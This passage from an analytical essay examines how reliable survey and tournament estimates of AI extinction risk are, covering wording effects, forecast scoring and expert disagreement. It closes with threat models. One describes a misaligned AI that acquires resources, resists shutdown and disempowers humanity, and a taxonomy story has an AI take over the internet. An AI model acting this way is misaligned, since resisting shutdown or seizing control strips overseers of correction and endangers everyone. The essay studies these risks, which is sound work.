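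AI Impacts tried to rule out this selection bias. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. The stronger evidence is that the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm.

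This is good evidence that people already very worried about AI did not produce the 5% median, though those who never replied might have answered differently. It also makes the figure less informative about the risk itself, because some of the respondents who gave that answer could not remember ever having thought about the subject. AI Impacts advises treating the numbers as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, but argues that they at least refute the claim that nobody working in AI is worried.

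Selection may also explain part of the gap between XPT's two groups. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But specialists were also more pessimistic about other dangers. The median nuclear expert gave nuclear war a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about forty times the superforecasters' 0.074%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians for extinction from any cause of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. The medians are compatible with specialists knowing things that generalists do not, and also with people choosing to study a danger because they already fear it.

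The LEAP results suggest that estimates depend a good deal on which experts are asked. XPT's AI experts gave a global catastrophe from AI a 12% chance by 2100. Four years later, the LEAP experts' median for almost the same outcome was lower, even assuming rapid progress. AI had become far more capable by then, which would ordinarily raise such estimates. Growing confidence in safeguards could have lowered them, but the more likely reason is that LEAP recruited a larger and more varied group.

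*The Economics of p(doom)* attributes part of the disagreement among experts to differences in how familiar they are with the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of the AI experts in a 2025 survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

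Disagreement over extinction need not carry over to smaller AI disasters. In LEAP's ninth wave, superforecasters gave a higher median probability than experts (70% versus 62%) that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public's median was 35%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They differed over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

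### What the median hides

A median is the middle answer in an ordered list, so it does not show how far apart the other answers are. Suppose five people put the risk at 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%, and another five put it at 0.0001%, 0.001%, 3%, 40% and 90%. Both groups have a median of 3%, but only the first group comes close to agreeing.

XPT's AI experts were more like the second group. Apart from two much lower answers, their published individual estimates of extinction by 2100 were scattered from one in a thousand to near certainty. The superforecasters' highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. For superforecasters and experts together, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, a nearly 400,000-fold difference.

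Some of these answers were probably careless. Participants later recalled that some teammates had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and that others had hardly joined the discussion. Ratios between very small numbers can also exaggerate a disagreement. One in a billion and one in a million differ by a factor of a thousand, but a government would probably respond to both the same way.

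Neither problem is a reason to dismiss the spread. The same superforecasters agreed more closely about extinction from nuclear war, mostly putting it around one in a thousand, so their disagreement about AI did not come only from a general difficulty with small probabilities. The experts' range is also wide enough to matter in practice, since someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity this century will want very different policies from someone who thinks it almost certain.

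The spread is narrower among like-minded people, but still wide. Half of the summit attendees gave answers between 14% and 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About two-thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

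When opinion splits into camps, the median can also depend heavily on who is in the sample. If 51 people on a panel say 1% and 50 say 30%, the median is 1%. If one person switches from 1% to 30%, the median rises to 30%, even though the other 100 answers are the same. A change in the median from one survey to the next may therefore reflect a slight change in who was sampled.

Even after allowing for all this, the disagreement is large. XPT's participants had the same definitions, deadlines and background material, and four months to persuade one another, but the medians of the two groups stayed a factor of eight apart. Better-organised debates might have brought people closer together. One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussions over too many questions and left too little time for the central disputes, such as how powerful AI would become. Past accuracy offers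 no easy way to choose between the groups, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found them about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions.

In triage terms, these estimates have poor reliability because they depend heavily on the assessor. The two XPT groups nevertheless nearly agreed on how to divide resources among the threats to humanity. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI in only one exercise, at the end of the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks. However, all of these choices were between possible catastrophes, so nobody had to weigh AI extinction against the harms that AI is already causing.

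## Do the estimates stay the same when the question is worded differently?

The disagreement between forecasters would matter less if each of them had a stable opinion. Researchers can check this by rewording the survey question and seeing whether the answers change. In one experiment with members of the public, rewording the question lowered the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of more than half a million.

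### Percentages and odds

Alongside XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. The median respondent, answering in percentages, gave humanity a 5% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

The organisers then went back to the same people with ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance.

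| Outcome by 2100 | Median in percent | Median in odds, after the examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction from AI alone, though people who retell the experiment sometimes apply it to extinction from all causes. With about 8 billion people alive, the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million lowers expected deaths from 160 million to about 270, which is enough to reverse almost any policy.

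Much of the drop probably comes from anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward numbers they have already seen. Most percentages people see lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may give a small whole number. 1 in 20 looks enormous next to a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. But the organisers changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered more.

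The lower answers may be no closer to what people believe. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the tournament, said his team later removed the rarest events from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only "very unlikely". If so, they didn't hold either 2% or 1 in 30 million as an opinion before the survey. Karger also recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

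At the time of the interview, Karger's team had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. He thought the result should still worry anyone who relies on those groups' estimates, because the public's first answers had been so similar to them. Even a thousandfold drop, far smaller than the public's, would cut the AI experts' median from 3% to 3 in 100,000.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, doubts that the effect carries over to her respondents. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines had had more time to compare the risk with other rare events, yet their figures were similar to those of the rest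 or somewhat higher.

Her first argument assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. If they start with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, they could easily turn that into 5%. The other two arguments are stronger, though people who have thought about the subject for years may have become attached to a percentage. Giving researchers the odds version would test this more directly.

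It would still be unclear which version to believe. Karger's group was trying to find out by asking people about dangers with known death rates, such as lightning, and checking which question format produced the most accurate answers. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better. But the format that works best for lightning might still fail for extinction, since nobody can check those answers against death records.

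### Rewording the question for researchers

AI Impacts has tested milder changes of wording on AI researchers themselves. Of the four questions about extinction or similar outcomes in its 2023 survey, the one about the long run required respondents to assume that someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task, and then to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

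| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will they do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will the long-run outcome be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The medians look stable, but the answers are not very consistent with each other. The third question got a higher figure than the first, which it should not have, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end humanity. Chance would seldom produce the 3-point gap between their means in groups this large, and the smaller 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

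The fourth question produced the lowest mean, even though "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and the assumption of very powerful AI should make such outcomes more likely. Respondents may have given lower probabilities because they also had to assign some probability to good outcomes.

Adding the 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. The unchanged median is reassuring only if respondents believe that almost all the danger falls within a century. They may instead have paid little attention to the deadline.

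Questions about timing showed a clearer effect. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of AI that outperforms humans at every task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimated the chance of such AI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. AI Impacts does not know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally. Compared with the previous survey, researchers expected human-level performance 13 years sooner under one phrasing and 48 years sooner under another.

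Some wording changes made no detectable difference. When AI Impacts added work on biased AI systems to its examples of safety research, the share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority stayed about the same.

Rewording the question therefore usually changes researchers' estimates by a factor of two or less, compared with a factor of more than half a million for the public. Nobody has given both groups the same test, so this does not show that researchers have steadier opinions. Grace and her co-authors accept that even a large group's combined answer may be inaccurate if seemingly unimportant changes in wording greatly change the answers.

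### The dispute over the survey's premises

Other critics think every version of the questions pushes respondents towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would surpass humans at everything.

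That assumption cannot explain the 5% median, because it appeared only in the question about long-run outcomes, and the three extinction questions without it had medians at least as high. Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This objection is harder to answer because Grace concedes that she does not know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and some of them mentioned other disasters in their comments. Headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

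Grace defends the survey's 15% response rate as normal for its size. Across 199 surveys the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate is around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace's defense does not address this complaint, because a response rate measures only the share of invited people who replied.

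### Open and closed questions

Researchers can also avoid suggesting extinction to respondents by letting them name their own concerns. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked 4,260 people who had written AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

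Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk, which the team defined broadly enough to include any catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Keeping AI aligned with human values or under control accounted for 4.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Those two categories and existential risk are the three most closely related to AI takeover, and together they cover at most 8.4% of the answers, or less if any answers fell into more than one.

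This result is compatible with AI Impacts' 5%, because the UCL figure is a share of answers and the AI Impacts figure is a probability. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about unemployment, perhaps because it seems closer or more certain.

The UCL survey shows how much an open question can lower a figure. It also let respondents tick several possible harms from a list. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, although only 8.8% of the written answers named misinformation as the greatest worry. Many respondents were therefore concerned about misinformation without naming it as their greatest worry, so the 3.4% figure for extinction is weak evidence that the rest dismiss that risk.

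O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special powers of prediction, and for not letting them describe risk in other terms. Their own question allows this and is closer to a question about priorities. But it is about what worries people personally, which may differ from where they think governments or charities should spend money first.

Grace, in turn, considers the UCL method weaker and puts its response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited, and the lower one matches the 4,260 included in the analysis. The 5,318 who finished make up about 5% of those invited, compared with a 14% response rate for AI Impacts, which paid its respondents. Most people invited to each survey did not respond, and the surveys drew on different groups of researchers,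 so wording may not be the only reason their results differ.

### When a forecast is not a probability

Researchers can also misreport an answer after asking a carefully worded question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2025 with LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

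The institute first called these predicted vote shares probabilities, but the two can differ widely. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance. Likewise, an election forecaster can expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Readers could spot the mistake because they had the exact wording of the question. But the institute's correction did not supply the missing probabilities, and nobody can work them out from the vote shares alone. Anyone who used the 23% to combine the panel's separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress would be weighting them with the wrong quantity.

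### Asking again after an argument

An estimate can also change when the wording stays the same. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares therefore helped measure his own effect on the audience.

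Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but the group is too small to show how experts in general would react.

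These high figures are not comparable with the AI researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and the investigators had changed AI Impacts' question by adding the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They also replaced open-ended answers with seven ranges. The lowest ran up to 5%, so the XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% would both have fallen within it. The middle range was 40–60%, which an unsure respondent might have picked just because it was in the middle.

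Changing an estimate after hearing a new argument doesn't by itself show that the estimate is unreliable. If people had just been answering inconsistently, about as many should have lowered their estimates as raised them. But no comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

Confidence also rose, and most among people who had known little about the subject. They had spent about an hour on it, and most had just changed their estimates, so feeling sure of an estimate is weak evidence that it is stable.

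## Can forecasting track records show whose estimate to trust?

People who cannot judge the arguments about AI risk could trust whoever has forecast best in the past, much as a patient who knows no medicine can choose a surgeon by looking up the results of past operations. This requires forecasters with good records on checkable questions, and evidence that their skill carries over to questions about extinction. Researchers have begun to collect the records, but there is hardly any evidence that the skill carries over.

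### The first scores from XPT

In XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a median AI extinction risk of 0.38% and AI experts gave 3%. Participants also answered short-range questions about AI, energy and weapons, and 38 of these had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the third percentile.

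Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Neither rule is useful for forecasting extinction, because there is no trend to extend and a prediction of no change would be right every year until extinction happened.

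On AI, both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The institute reports the probabilities they had given to four results:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
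| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker.

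The experts were also further off about climate technology. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may simply expect their own technologies to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

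Forecasters underestimate AI on some tests but not others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were about right for two AI tests and fairly close for two others. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low, apparently in part because some respondents did not extend the existing trend.

The institute sorted XPT's participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Trusting the most accurate participants would therefore favour neither the optimists nor the pessimists.

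Skill at short-range questions may not help with forecasting extinction. The 38 questions may also have been too few to show who was skilled, in which case the scores would mostly reflect luck and could not correlate strongly with anything. More questions could distinguish between these explanations, but for now the track records give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%.

### What survival would prove

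Researchers cannot directly check how well calibrated extinction forecasts are, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score them. People could observe survival, but it would be only weak evidence about which group had been right.

A forecaster who gives a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 gives a 99.62% chance that it won't. For a forecaster who says 3%, the second figure is 97%. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that outcome will favour the lower forecast by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being right.

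Survival counts more heavily against very high forecasts:

| Forecast of extinction by 2100 | Chance it gives to survival | Factor by which survival favours a 0.38% forecast over it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 1.03 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

Continued human survival could therefore discredit people who consider extinction almost certain, but it would barely help us choose between the median forecasts of XPT's two groups. To favour the superforecasters by a factor of 20, we would need about 112 independent dangers, each with the same pair of forecasts, and none of them happening. Survival until 2030 would be even weaker evidence, favouring the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.0002, because the experts' median for that date was only 0.02%.

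Forecasts of disasters smaller than extinction could be scored, because people would survive to score them. XPT's experts gave AI a 12% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 2.13%. If such a catastrophe happened, the evidence would favour the experts' estimate by a factor of between five and six, but if it didn't, the evidence would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.11. The useful evidence would therefore arrive after the disaster that the forecasts were supposed to help prevent.

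Before XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom helped organise it, pointed out that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they blamed slow feedback and the difficulty of finding short-term events that stand in for long-term outcomes.

### Forecasts over decades

Old forecasts could show whether forecasting skill lasts over longer periods, but few can be scored. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that forecasters in past exercises were often too vague, rarely stated how confident they were, and sometimes predicted things that nobody could later check.

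Philip Tetlock, who later helped organise XPT, had collected some usable forecasts in 1988 and 1997. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about 20 countries was to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

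The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI.

| Forecasts 25 years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Giving every case the actual average rate |
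|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secessions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters, who were well-educated generalists. Both groups also beat the rule in the last column, even though that rule uses an average that nobody could have known in advance. Across all three periods, and leaving out answers of exactly 50%, the specialists gave a probability above 50% in 74% of the cases where a country did go nuclear, compared with 41% for the generalists. In triage terms, they had better sensitivity. They were not just raising more alarms, because they also had a better positive predictive value. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for the generalists.

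This is encouraging but limited evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The specialists' success depends on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and only 4 specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage. One explanation the researchers offer is that the engineering principles behind a bomb are better understood than the politics that moves a border. Extinction from AI would depend on both a fast-changing technology and political decisions, so the nuclear result may not carry over.

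Larger collections of forecasts do not establish how quickly accuracy declines over longer time horizons. An analyst writing as niplav found almost no correlation between how long a question ran and how accurate people were on two forecasting sites. That could mean that the time horizon has little effect on accuracy, or that people ask easier questions about the distant future.

Tetlock's 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which resembles extinction more closely because it had no recent precedents. The proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within 10 years, and the others gave 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups' average forecasts for a 100-year period were 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more skilled does not help in choosing a long-range estimate.

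The specialists' better score is also fragile, because they would have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show that their low estimates were right, either. Even with a 5% risk every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting from 1997 to 2022 without one.

### Can anyone justify a probability without a track record?

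Forecasters could still earn trust by explaining how they reached their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no available explanation is good enough, whether the estimate is based on past cases, a theory or personal judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

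Even plentiful data may not include events extreme enough to support a reliable estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolates from a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and gets a 3 in a billion chance of an attack that kills everyone over 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span only three orders of magnitude, and the calculation assumes that the same pattern holds for another seven. A slight departure from that pattern could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

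A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call the assumptions behind such estimates far shakier than those about asteroids. Even a correct arrival date would not show whether people could control such a system.

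That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guessing. They say XPT's participants mostly explained their figures with speculation, such as AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. A forecaster with a good enough record might deserve trust without an explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is impossible to tell from records who exaggerates rare dangers.

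They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but their forecasts differ on only 1% of events, and by at most one percentage point. To have a 95% chance of seeing F score better, a researcher would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

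If G's lowest forecast is ε (here 0.01), the expected difference between the average scores is on the order of ε³ under the Brier score and ε² under the logarithmic score. Luck causes far more variation than this, so the number of forecasts needed to detect the difference grows as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score.

The numbers are this large only if F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The rest would not help compare F and G, who would answer them identically.

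Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, and none happens. If 1% had been right, there would have been only a 5% chance that none of them would happen. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that a habit of exaggerating rare risks can't be detected, though XPT's 38 resolved questions are far too few to detect it.

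AI forecasters could answer thousands of such questions cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, though the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection that is harder to answer. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because predicting elections has so little to do with predicting aliens. Similarly, a forecaster could pass a test on a thousand ordinary rare events and still be badly wrong about AI.

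Subject experts and forecasting specialists tied overall in XPT, and the experts gave higher probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's smaller claims, made before the scores were available. They said that anyone who trusts estimates of AI extinction risk should prefer those of forecasting specialists, because past research had found that subject experts perform worse.

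### Are unreliable numbers better than words?

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended explicit forecasts in a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor's own suggestion that the risk might be "negligible" is as hard to check as a figure of 3%, and harder to interpret.

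Numerical estimates also show how people would respond to new evidence. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The worried person had given such an attack an 80% chance, so their estimate rises only to 10.2%. The sceptic had given it 1%, and their estimate jumps to one in a thousand.

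The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, alone gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "extremely unlikely" before the attack and "very unlikely" after it. The worried person's numbers are consistent but could still be a thousand times too high.

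Hickman also gives a real example, a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while the press ran headlines saying that an invasion was unlikely or would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast gave readers a clearer warning than those headlines did, but a single success cannot show that the forecasts were well calibrated. The forecasters could also watch troop movements and diplomacy, and they learned the answer within weeks.

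Her strongest argument is that published numbers make people accountable. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others can give less weight to their claim that AI is overhyped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, but they warn that a precise milestone may not mean much. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

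Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that nobody has justified a particular probability of extinction, but this applies to tiny figures as much as large ones, so it does not show that the risk is low. Hickman shows that stating a number is useful even when it is a guess, because other people can compare it with their own and look for contradictions. She does not show that forecasters' numbers are close to the truth.

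Scoring the forecasts may still resolve part of the disagreement in XPT. Some of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will count against the superforecasters' doubts that such AI would arrive soon. But those doubts explain only part of their low extinction estimate. They also disagree with the experts about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it, which a correct forecast of its arrival would not settle.

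## Do experts agree on which threats are real?

Two forecasters who both give AI a 5% chance of ending humanity may be imagining different events. One may fear a system that seizes power, and the other a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Paramedics using START check the same five things because doctors agree on the signs that an injured person is dying. People who assess AI risk would need similar agreement about threat models, or accounts of how AI would cause a catastrophe.

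### Four threat models

In a takeover, developers build AI that is far more capable than people but has aims the developers did not intend. Resources and continued operation help with almost any aim, so the system acquires resources, resists being switched off, and treats people as obstacles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects this from any misaligned superintelligence. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes the institute's prediction that such a system would "disempower and wipe out humanity, either directly or as a side-effect".

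In misuse, a terrorist group or a government deliberately uses AI to cause harm it lacks the skills to cause alone, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. The AI doesn't have to rebel against human control for this to happen.

People could also lose influence gradually, without any attack. If AI does more and more jobs better than people, companies and governments may hand decisions over to it one at a time, each for a sensible reason. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread widely today partly because economies and states need people's labour, thinking and consent. Once AI removes that need, strikes and votes may lose their force.

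The fourth threat is that AI makes existing struggles for power more dangerous. Armies might automate their responses, so that a border incident could escalate into a war that nobody can stop. Or a small group with the best systems might gain permanent control, which a survey about extinction would not count if nobody died.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which AI helps kill all or almost all humans. It sorts these by who, if anyone, intends the killing, and includes a story for each class.

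| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story | Closest threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots dominate the economy and the electorate, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve | Gradual loss of influence |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each violation of a red line with a larger attack | Conflict |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its staff | Conflict and misuse |
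| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a global attack in a simulated world until it works | Misuse |
| AI systems | A social media AI obtains a more general system, which takes over the internet; the machines later use people as raw material | Takeover |

The five classes cover every possible case, because either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. This doesn't show that any of the stories is likely, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. They say that each class needs different preventive measures, but intent is an awkward guide to prevention. If a misaligned system destroyed humanity as a side effect of some other project, the case would go in the first row with the robots and the solar panels, although preventing it would take quite different work. The company's pathogen and a terrorist's could be the same virus, and an inspector who found it in a laboratory could not determine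 the motive from the virus itself.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

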